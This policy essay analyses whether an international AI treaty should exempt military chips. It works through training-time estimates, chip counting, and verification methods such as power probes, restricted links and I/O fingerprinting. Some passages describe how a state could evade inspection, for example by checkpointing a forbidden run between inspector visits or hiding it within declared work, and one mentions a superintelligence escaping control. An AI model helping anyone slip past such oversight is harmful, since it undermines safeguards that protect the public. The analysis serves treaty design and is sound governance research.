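### The case for exempting military compute

An agreement on AI would achieve little without the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militarily powerful countries will join only if an agreement suits their national security interests. An exemption that persuaded them to join could be worth having even if it left some dangerous work unchecked.

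The agreement could still cover most of the world's AI chips, even with a modest exemption for those owned by defence ministries. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, though some of these companies may rent chips to armed forces.

Secrecy is also a serious concern. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a government would have to reveal the location of its military clusters to its main rival. It might also have to move smaller clusters into a few declared facilities, partly so that other countries could more easily watch the chips and, if necessary, disable them. As a last resort, Article XII would allow cyberattacks and military strikes on chips used in violation of the agreement, so military leaders might see the register of clusters as a list of targets.

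The draft also lists, as one possible method, equipment that would let the Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them. A government could insist on other methods, but the possibility of a remote shutdown gives armed forces a reason to seek an exemption even if they have nothing to hide.

Under a production cap, armed forces would also need a continuing supply of chips. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues, so a military could not rely on an old stockpile for decades, as the US Navy can with its uranium.

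None of this requires a complete exemption. Armed forces could have a share of production, and limits on what inspectors see, without being allowed to do training runs that would be illegal for everyone else. Under the draft, they could keep using existing AI models and adapt them within limits. A government might still want to do larger runs because it feared losing a future war to a better-equipped rival. But its rival would have the same fear, and exempting both would let the race continue.

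### The case against

The most dangerous AI projects might be military ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that governments will be involved in future major AI projects, and that well-resourced governments will be the ones trying to evade the rules. If so, an agreement that exempted government compute would leave out the projects it most needed to control.

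That is a planning assumption, and private companies have led AI development so far. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret government facilities probably did not exist yet. But an exemption could help create them. If only defence ministries could legally train the largest models, governments would have a reason to move that work into defence programmes, and companies a reason to seek defence contracts. A clause like the EU's, which covers contractors, would make this easier.

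Scher and colleagues believe that a superintelligent system could escape human control and kill everyone, whoever built it and for whatever purpose. On that view, a single exempt data centre could defeat the agreement. The worst outcome of exempting naval fuel is less severe, because one secretly built bomb would be a disaster but would not end all human life.

The argument has less force for the many people who do not share this fear of extinction. But Scher and colleagues also warn of AI that could weaken nuclear deterrence and encourage a country to strike first. Armed forces are the most likely developers of such systems, so someone who worried only about war would still have a reason to oppose a broad military exemption.

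Exempt sites would also be unusually hard to monitor by other means. Scher and Thiergart argue that where monitoring technology is not ready, inspectors can often compensate with more physical access. A military exemption would remove that access. Intelligence agencies might try to monitor the sites instead, but Scher and colleagues note that they may be unable to find out what a rival does inside its military facilities.

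Suspicion could damage the agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Their draft permits force in response to "credible evidence" of a violation, and a government would struggle to disprove a false report about an uninspected data centre. The United States had similar difficulty disproving Russia's claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Some inspection would therefore protect an honest defence ministry as well as other countries.

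These objections apply most strongly to exempting military compute from both the rules and inspection, and less strongly if the ban on large training runs still applies and inspectors can confirm compliance without seeing everything else. Article VII(5) aims for the latter, but it depends on monitoring technology that does not yet work well enough and that armed forces would have to trust.

Governments might be more willing to accept monitoring if it were introduced in stages. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That restricts one military use of AI without limiting or inspecting any chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could next exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including each system's purpose and the location and capacity of the data centres. They would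 then test ways of checking chip use before a full agreement took effect. Armed forces could learn from those tests how much the monitoring revealed, but their chips would remain largely unchecked in the meantime.

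## How much forbidden AI training could an exemption hide?

The danger of exempting military chips depends partly on how many chips the exemption covers. Sixteen might need years for a training run that ten thousand could finish over a weekend. The time follows from a short formula:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training. It is always below 100% because chips spend some time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

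### From 16 chips to 10,000

Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They rate an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Halving the precision of the numbers roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the peak for 8-bit numbers is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. At 50% utilisation, the sum for the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is:

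- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

The limit on cluster size is meant to make an illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worthwhile.

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. It could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in under five days and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in 117 days. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, and would take the same cluster 19 months.

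These times assume good engineering. With 16-bit numbers and 30% utilisation, 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about four days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 13 months to reach 10²⁶. The chips also need fast connections to one another, so 10,000 scattered among ships, aircraft and bases would be far less useful for a single training run than the same number in one building.

A government could also start from an existing AI model. The draft sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, on further training of such models, and 100 H100-equivalents would reach it in about 12 days.

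Money would not be much of an obstacle. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, not counting the building and its power supply. That is about a fifth of the price of the two reactor cores for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*.

### Exempt shares of a capped supply

Suppose an agreement capped world production at one million H100-equivalents a year and exempted a fixed share for one country's armed forces. The table shows how long the exempt chips would take to complete a forbidden training run, using either one year's supply or the stock accumulated over five years.

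| Exempt share | New H100-equivalents per year | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Stock after five years | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP with that stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 5,000 | 234 days |
| 1% | 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 50,000 | 23 days |
| 10% | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 500,000 | 2.3 days |

The table assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation throughout. It also assumes that all the exempt chips sit in one data centre and are used only for the forbidden run, that none of them fails or retires within five years, and that the armed forces own no AI chips at the start.

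Most of these assumptions exaggerate the danger, since a real military would use most of its chips for lawful work. But a military that diverted only a tenth of its chips under the 1% exemption would still have 1,000 available for forbidden training after a year, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. The assumption that armed forces start with nothing understates the danger, because some already have large computers.

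Limiting the exempt owner to a fixed share of each year's chip supply does not by itself limit what the owner can do, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The owner could also start training before the stock builds up. If deliveries were spread evenly and each new chip joined the training run on arrival, even the 0.1% share could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about two and a half years.

Such a run could also be hidden among ordinary work. Twenty-eight hours is 0.3% of a year, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and still spend 99.7% of its time on the work its owner had declared. Inspectors who knew only the data centre's total use over a year would have little chance of noticing the run.

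### The effect of better algorithms

The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years, or 27 times less.

This greatly weakens the protection that a small exempt share offers. At its first-year size, the 0.1% share would need 3.2 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After three years it would have grown to 3,000 H100-equivalents, which could get the same result in about two weeks. Better algorithms would soon matter more than new chips, because over five years the exempt stock would grow fivefold while the operations needed would fall by a factor of 243.

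The limits in an agreement would have to fall at the same rate to keep their effect. Within three years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would fall by a factor of 27, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 0.6, so even a single H100 would exceed it.

The threefold rate is an average, and it might not continue. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would also ban much of the research that produces such improvements. If that ban worked, progress would slow, and the danger from a given number of exempt chips would grow more slowly. But an exempt laboratory could do some of the banned research, since it would have the chips to run experiments and the secrecy to hide them.

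### How much AI compute exists

A cap of one million H100-equivalents a year would be very low by present standards. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The sales estimate is higher than the 15 million Epoch reported in January. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million. All these figures rest on company accounts, press reports and analysts' guesses, and Epoch does not deduct retired chips.

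Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the total 8-bit computing capacity of AI chips rose 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, gives the end of that year as the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's other figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, so the total a year later would be about 31 million. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

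Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is twice the example's cap for a full year.

An exemption set as a percentage can therefore sound safer than it is. The world stock roughly tripled during 2025, so about 13 million H100-equivalents must have been sold that year. If governments capped annual sales at that level, a 0.1% exemption would exempt 13,000 H100-equivalents a year, enough to perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

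H100-equivalents also understate how well newer chips run finished AI systems. Li's research estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can serve eight times as much work as the older H200 on long AI tasks with many steps, although its advantage in 8-bit speed is much smaller. The estimate is rough, because the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput in a test with a real model. But an army that had secretly trained a forbidden system could run many more copies of it on its exempt chips than their H100-equivalents would suggest.

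### How much of it is military?

None of these estimates separates out the chips that armed forces and intelligence agencies use. Epoch tracks designers, owners and large AI developers. It finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but these national shares do not show how much of that compute serves the military.

The United States publishes some details of its government supercomputers. El Capitan, an Energy Department machine in California, does classified work on nuclear weapons. It has roughly 44,000 AMD processors, each about as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six and a half hours and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 27 days. This one known government computer already exceeds four years' supply under the 1% exemption in the example, though it is meant for physics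 simulations and its size is no evidence that anyone trains large AI models on it.

The number of AI chips in classified clouds is harder to estimate. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering work at every level of secrecy. The spending ceiling is not enough to work out how many AI chips the companies have set aside, since they could also provide storage and ordinary computing under the contract.

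Dedicated military production probably supplies few of the most advanced AI chips. The United States has offered Intel up to $3 billion to make chips for defence under the Secure Enclave programme, but that sum does not show how many AI chips, if any, the programme will produce. TSMC dominates AI chip production, and the main exception is Huawei, whose Chinese production chain accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch. A military that wants the best chips must therefore get most of them from the same factories as civilian buyers.

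Epoch could not trace roughly 4.5 million chips to a named company. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of these are attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some entirely unknown. A cluster of 10,000 chips would be only 0.3% of those 3.36 million.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The smuggling estimate is poor evidence of how many chips would escape under an agreement, because these chips evaded export controls, which are much weaker than a system that tracks every chip from the factory. But it shows that governments don't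 know where all the existing chips are.

### Can military compute be told apart?

The chips that train large AI systems are general-purpose products, whereas a chip that controls a missile may be recognisably military. A defence ministry and an advertising company can buy the same Nvidia server. An inspector who examined it would learn its speed, its memory and perhaps its serial number, but not whether it was meant for a military or a civilian owner.

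Ownership of AI chips is an unreliable guide to who uses them because so many users rent. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Four of the five share the Pentagon's cloud contract. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies. The same firm may therefore serve an intelligence agency, an AI developer and a bank from similar machines.

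A whole data centre can change users without any chips being moved. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. A defence ministry could rent an exempt data centre to a company in the same way, or a company could sign a defence contract and claim that this made its own data centre military.

Location is an incomplete test too, because chips can be used remotely. Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train language models on American chips in data centres outside China (Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*). Such rental is generally legal under American export rules, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Technology that reported a chip's location would detect a chip moved to a secret base, but not someone at the base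 using a chip in a civilian data centre abroad.

### The evidence from China

American export policy has already tried to separate military from civilian users. In January 2026 the United States began to allow case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China if exporters certified that military-linked users would not have access to them. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

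CNAS argues that buyers inside China can easily pass chips on, and that front companies can hide who ordered them. It cites research suggesting that Huawei used the company Sophgo to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC. A certificate would also depend on Chinese cloud companies reporting their own customers, although Chinese law requires those companies to assist the armed forces and security services.

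Contracts provide more direct evidence of the connection. CNAS cites a study by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which found that nearly three-quarters of organisations that had won more than one AI-related contract from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Bresnick describes another of the centre's studies, which examined thousands of PLA procurement documents. In them, the PLA requests drone swarms, analysis of battlefield data and tools to help commanders make decisions. In some, it asks for American-designed chips, which Bresnick thinks third-party distributors probably supply.

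The PLA can also benefit from civilian chips it never uses. DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware, appears repeatedly in the procurement documents. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, mentions dozens of PLA tenders for tools built on these models. If a company trains a model for the public and an army later adapts it, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the original training to count as military.

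This evidence doesn't show that every large Chinese data centre serves the PLA. Procurement documents record what officers asked for, and Bresnick notes that many requests involved small sums and short deadlines. Some uses, especially recognising objects in images, don't need advanced chips. CNAS, IAPS and Bresnick all argue against loosening export controls, so they have reason to stress how hard the separation is. The certificates have had little testing because, according to Bresnick, China had not approved H200 imports by June 2026.

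The same difficulty arises in the United States. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth a total of $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If an agreement exempted "military compute", each government would have an incentive to apply the term broadly at home and narrowly abroad. Export controls try to keep chips out of military hands, while an exemption would have to keep exempt chips from being used for forbidden work, but both depend on distinguishing military users from civilian ones.

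Governments could identify a classified computer in a guarded building, with no connection to outside networks, much more reliably than they could label individual chips or cloud customers as military. The computer's owner and location would be clear even if its work was secret.

### How chips differ from naval fuel

Armed forces could use either naval fuel or military compute for a forbidden purpose. The physical differences between the two affect how easily armed forces could misuse them and how easily others could notice.

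| | Naval fuel | AI chips | Effect on the case for an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| After misuse | Uranium is missing from the declared stock | All the chips are still there | Against |
| Preparation for misuse | Remove and process the material | Load different software | Against |
| Physical evidence | Missing uranium, opened seals, radioactive traces | Power use that may look normal | Against |
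| Dangerous amount | About 25 kg of U-235 for one bomb | No fixed minimum, since fewer chips take longer | Mixed |
| Useful life | Stored uranium lasts for decades | About four years at the frontier of AI training | In favour |
| Electricity | None needed in storage | About 1,000 watts per chip | In favour |
| Supply | Large stocks already exist | Nearly all new chips come through one manufacturer | In favour |

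The most serious difference is that chips can be reused. A reactor consumes its fuel, and a government that takes 27 kg of weapon-grade uranium for a bomb no longer has it for a submarine. If inspectors had measured the stock beforehand, they could in principle find the loss. Training doesn't use up chips, so a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could carry out about 300 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and inspectors who counted the chips afterward would find none missing.

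Uranium in a submarine also has to come out of the reactor and go through chemical processing before anyone can misuse it, whereas a data centre's operators only have to start another program. Engineers routinely save a model's progress during training so that they can resume after a fault. Operators could use the same method to stop a forbidden run before an inspection and restart it afterwards.

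This contrast is weaker for uranium that has not yet gone into a reactor, such as the American naval reserve. A large store of fresh HEU is more like a stock of exempt chips than a sealed core is, although making bombs would still use up the uranium.

The finished products also differ. A bomb contains a substantial amount of metal that somebody has to make, store and guard, while a trained AI model is a set of numbers that fits on a few storage drives. The model's owner could copy it to another building even with inspectors watching the chips.

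A government would struggle to make a bomb with less than about one significant quantity of uranium, so a strict limit can prevent one altogether, unless it allows enough weapon-grade fuel for a submarine core. AI training has no such minimum. Halving the number of chips doubles the training time, but a patient government could still finish. Keeping an exemption small therefore delays forbidden training but doesn't prevent it, and the delay shrinks each year as training requires less computing.

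Several differences favour an exemption for compute. One is that chips lose their value much faster than uranium. Epoch found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, and closer to two years for all notable models. Armed forces with exempt chips would have to keep asking for new ones, giving other governments repeated chances to count or refuse them.

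The ageing of chips would probably matter less under the agreement than it does now. Companies replace chips mainly because newer ones do more work for the same money and electricity. If a cap kept rivals from buying many new chips, old ones would stay useful for longer. A military that cared more about secrecy than its electricity bill could keep running them until they failed. Better algorithms would also let it do more with the same chips.

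Data centres need electricity and cooling, which makes them easier to find than a store of uranium. Ten thousand chips at 1,000 watts each draw 10 megawatts, and servers, network and cooling can roughly double that. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips could go undetected and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, but it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

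Satellites help most in finding undeclared sites. An exempt military data centre would not need to hide its cooling plant, because everyone would expect it to use power. Satellites could show that it existed and roughly how large it was, but they might not reveal whether it was doing forbidden work, because lawful work might draw a similar amount of electricity.

The concentrated supply chain is a stronger argument for an exemption. Because so few companies make the essential parts, governments could count new chips as they left the factory and deliver only the agreed number to armed forces. They could not do this with the large stocks of naval fuel that already exist. But factory records would not cover chips that armed forces had bought before the agreement, or the time they rented on civilian machines.

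It is easier to limit how much compute a military has because chips age, need power and have to come from suppliers, but none of this shows what the military does with them. An exemption for a small, counted number of chips would therefore be safer than an open-ended one, but even 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day.

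## What would a checkable exemption for military compute require?

A checkable exemption would free armed forces from some inspections, but not from the count of chips or the ban on large training runs. Other governments would know how many exempt chips existed and where they were, and would have some evidence of what the chips were doing. Negotiators could introduce the checks in stages, starting with counting, which needs much less new technology than finding out what a chip computes.

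### Counting the chips and fixing their place

Inspectors would record every new AI chip at the factory and deduct it from the production cap, whether the buyer was civilian or military. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow chips through the manufacture of the processor and its memory, then through testing, packaging and assembly into servers. AI chips have large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, so they are easy to distinguish from the phone chips that some of the same plants make. These records would show how many new chips each military received, but not how many it already had.

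Existing chips are harder to account for than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that governments could track new chips and control known sites even if a violation came to need far less computing. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the world's AI chips, although it looked just for large sites. But if no new chips go missing, governments need to search only once, when the agreement starts. Each military would therefore have to declare its existing chips in the opening count, or it would begin with a secret reserve.

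The agreement would also limit each country's total exempt stock, not just its yearly deliveries. The limit would be measured in H100-equivalents, so a military that had reached it could receive new chips only after giving up old ones with the same total computing power. Rivals would then know the most computing power a military could lawfully hold under the exemption.

Inspectors would follow each exempt chip to a declared site, check its serial number on arrival, and later confirm by random checks that it was still there. Suppose 50 chips are missing from a site that should hold 5,000, which is 1% of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips, the chance that they pick at least one missing chip is:

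- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Fifty H100s would need almost eight months to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a check like this every few months would probably reveal the loss before they reached it.

A limit on the size of each site would slow forbidden runs, because chips in separate places are harder to use together, but it would also give inspectors more places to visit. The draft would forbid countries from spreading their chips over so many sites that monitoring became infeasible. It would also have them try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, because mixed sites are harder to check.

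Inspectors could meter each site's electricity and monitor its network cables from outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 methods of controlling AI hardware and considers coarse power monitoring ready for use. A meter can show whether a site draws more power than its declared chips should need. It cannot by itself distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

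Checks would continue until a chip was retired. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. A military could instead return chips to civilian use, where full inspection would resume, as it does when naval uranium returns to a peaceful activity. Without one of these steps, the national ceiling would soon do little to limit compute, because chips declared retired could still be used elsewhere.

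Governments could do most of this with serial numbers, meters, seals and cameras. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world, according to Scher and colleagues.

### Checking use without reading secrets

Finding out what the chips do is harder, so one approach is to limit what they can do. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its internal numbers. A finished model only has to take in a request and send back an answer, which for text is a tiny amount of data. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to everything outside. Each group could run a large model, but the groups could not efficiently train one together.

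Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would have to check that nobody had changed the cables, but they would not have to read any code.

Restricted links would be much more effective at stopping the largest training runs than at stopping smaller ones. At 50% utilisation, one group of 128 H100s would need 25 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but only 91 days to reach 10²⁴. Smaller groups would be slower and have less memory, which would limit the size of the models they could run.

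A chip that could run models but not train them would be a stricter solution. Scher and Thiergart list such chips among the technologies that engineers must start developing early, so a first agreement could not depend on them.

Inspectors could also try to recognise training from its physical traces. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models, did other work or sat idle. Their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not encountered. Training was recognisable mainly by the step in which the chip updates the model's parameters.

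The inspector owns the probe, so its readings are harder to falsify than those the chip reports to its owner. But the probe has to sit beside the chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that inspectors would probably have to monitor it on site all the time. They have not yet shown that the method works on other types of chip. An accuracy of 97% means about 30 wrong answers in every 1,000 recordings, so inspectors could not treat a single reading as proof of a violation.

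A different method checks the data that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway calculates hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the data that passes through. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. The inspector can later choose some hashes at random and require the owner to rerun the matching work in a secure facility, which reports whether the results agree. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

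The gateway deals with mutual suspicion by letting the owner see a copy of everything the inspector receives. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other side controls. The gateway would make it hard to send the results of a forbidden training run out through the cables unnoticed, but it would not prevent the run itself.

Cankaya and colleagues have published a detailed design but have not demonstrated a working device. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their design is for commercial data centres that answer customers' text requests. To use it, an intelligence agency would have to store its secret traffic for later checks and rerun some of it in a facility that its rival also trusted. The agency would probably object to that more than to the gateway itself.

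Automated reports from the hardware would reveal less. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an extra processor that would monitor an AI chip and issue digital receipts for its work. The owner could combine a month's receipts into a statement that a set of chips had done no AI work, or that none of their work belonged to a training run above an agreed size. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests using such processors in military data centres. The site could stay disconnected from outside networks and release only a brief statement of compliance, which would tell a rival almost nothing else. This method could not cover chips without the processor or secret sites.

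Such hardware would suit armed forces best, but it is among the least developed options. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still placed on-chip metering in a category that lacks working prototypes. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the technology to spread widely enough. He also argues that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as breaking an IAEA seal does, even if the hardware could not prevent it.

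Managed access needs no new technology. Most of a data centre's secrets are in its data and programs, so a military could switch off the screens and keep inspectors away from the keyboards while they counted chips, traced cables and checked seals. These checks would work well for confirming restricted links but poorly for finding out which programs the chips had run.

### The weakening boundary between running and training

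Restricted links and power probes both depend on the difference between training a model and running it, and that difference is shrinking. Developers can now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason longer, or by generating many answers and choosing among them. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that this sometimes takes as much computing as a small training run. It describes a growing view among researchers that limits on training compute are still useful for initial screening but cannot be the only rule. A military could therefore gain new abilities by using its exempt chips only to run existing models.

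Training also now involves more running of the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are ordinary use of the model and need little communication between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart also expect better distributed training methods to let many separate data centres work as one. As these methods improve, slow links will give less protection.

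Some uses of exempt chips could be dangerous even without training. If a model can do AI research, for example, a military could run it on those chips to design a better one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan everything a model reads and writes for forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other kinds of misuse, so adding a scan for this research would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that it covered everything would be much harder. Armed forces would also object to any scanner that read their requests. An exemption could therefore limit the size of training runs more reliably than it could control what a military did with a finished model.

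### Two rival states

Suppose two rivals, A and B, join an agreement that caps world production at one million H100-equivalents a year. Each may keep an exempt military stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents, with no more than 5,000 at any site. The chips last four years, so each military replaces 5,000 a year, and together they take 1% of world production. Restricted links divide every exempt site into groups of 128. Each country also has two million H100-equivalents in civilian data centres under full inspection.

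The table shows how long A's exempt chips would need for a forbidden run, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation.

| Chips that can work together | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole exempt stock (20,000) | 14 hours | 58 days |
| One site (5,000) | 56 hours | 234 days |
| One group (128) | 91 days | 25 years |

If A secretly removed the link restrictions at one site, inspectors who came every three months would have at least two chances to interrupt a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP could start and finish between visits, so preventing it would require the seals and cameras on the cables to work all the time.

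Power records would have a similar weakness. A's exempt stock can perform about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the records left 5% of that unexplained, the gap would be about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than a third of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but enough for 31 runs of 10²⁴. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues designed their methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They warn that small-scale uses could be lost in the margin of error of power sensors.

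A chip on its way through A's armed forces would pass several points where somebody could divert it.

| Point in the chip's life | Possible diversion | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | A leaves old chips out of its declaration | B's intelligence agencies, or A's own staff |
| Factory | More chips leave than the records show | Inspectors, who could compare the count with deliveries of memory |
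| Transport | The chip does not arrive | Inspectors at the receiving site |
| Use | The chip does forbidden work | Inspectors with sensors, or A's own staff |
| Repair | A supposedly broken chip works elsewhere | Inspectors who expect to see it destroyed |
| Retirement | Fewer chips reach destruction than left service | Inspectors who witness the destruction |

If a chip disappears after the count begins, inspectors can look for the gap between two records. They have nothing to compare if A never declared the chip, or if the chip stays in place and does forbidden work, though other people might still know about the violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but expect their success to depend on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A large secret training run would need more engineers than a small one, so somebody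 would be more likely to report it.

A's armed forces could also rent civilian chips. American export rules did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). When companies sell chips directly, they mostly check before the sale whether the buyer's declared use fits its business. The agreement between A and B would need a stricter rule that limited the exemption to separate military sites. Chips in a commercial data centre would stay under full inspection, whoever rented them.

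### Three policies compared

A and B could exempt their military chips completely, count them but inspect them lightly, as in the scenario, or inspect them like any others.

| | Full exemption | Counted but lightly inspected | No exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Armed forces reveal nothing | The rival learns each site's location, size and power use | The rival also learns about the work |
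| Equal treatment | Rich militaries gain most | Same checks, but probably unequal ceilings | Same rules for every user |
| Time to secretly perform 10²⁶ FLOP | Days, with enough chips | 234 days at one site without link restrictions | Depends on undeclared chips |
| Willingness to join | High among armed forces, lower among worried rivals | Uncertain | Lowest among military powers |

Under a full exemption, B would not know whether A's military had 20,000 chips or 200,000. With 200,000, A could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. B would have good reason to buy as many chips as it could afford, and so would A. The cap would then limit only civilian buyers.

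Without an exemption, full inspection would cover every declared chip. But A's armed forces would have the strongest reason to leave their old chips undeclared, and perhaps to keep A out of the agreement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the AI rules it examined. This is only weak evidence of what governments would demand in a treaty between rivals, because a government may accept limits on its own forces if the limits also bind its rival.

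Light inspection would give B much of the information it would lack under a full exemption, while A would reveal less than under full inspection. In this scenario it is the most promising of the three policies, but it would be difficult to extend to other countries on equal terms. The Chemical Weapons Convention can set the same one-tonne limit on the most restricted chemicals for each of its 193 parties. Exempting 20,000 H100-equivalents for each of that many countries would take 3.86 million, almost four years of capped production. A ceiling of 1,000 each would take only 193,000, but A and B would probably consider it far too low. They would have to give themselves higher ceilings than everyone else, which other countries could fairly compare to the two classes of state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

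The choice of policy would matter less in an open breakout, as long as the exempt stock stayed small. If A left the agreement, it could take over its two million civilian chips, which are a hundred times its exempt stock. If A could link a tenth of them efficiently, they would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days. The exempt stock is more dangerous before a breakout, because A could use it to train a forbidden system secretly and leave the agreement once the system was ready.

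B would also find it harder to stop a violation at a military site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a data centre as a reliable last resort, but inspectors could hardly do that at a base guarded by A's soldiers. The ceiling would therefore have to be low enough for B to tolerate without being able to cut the power.

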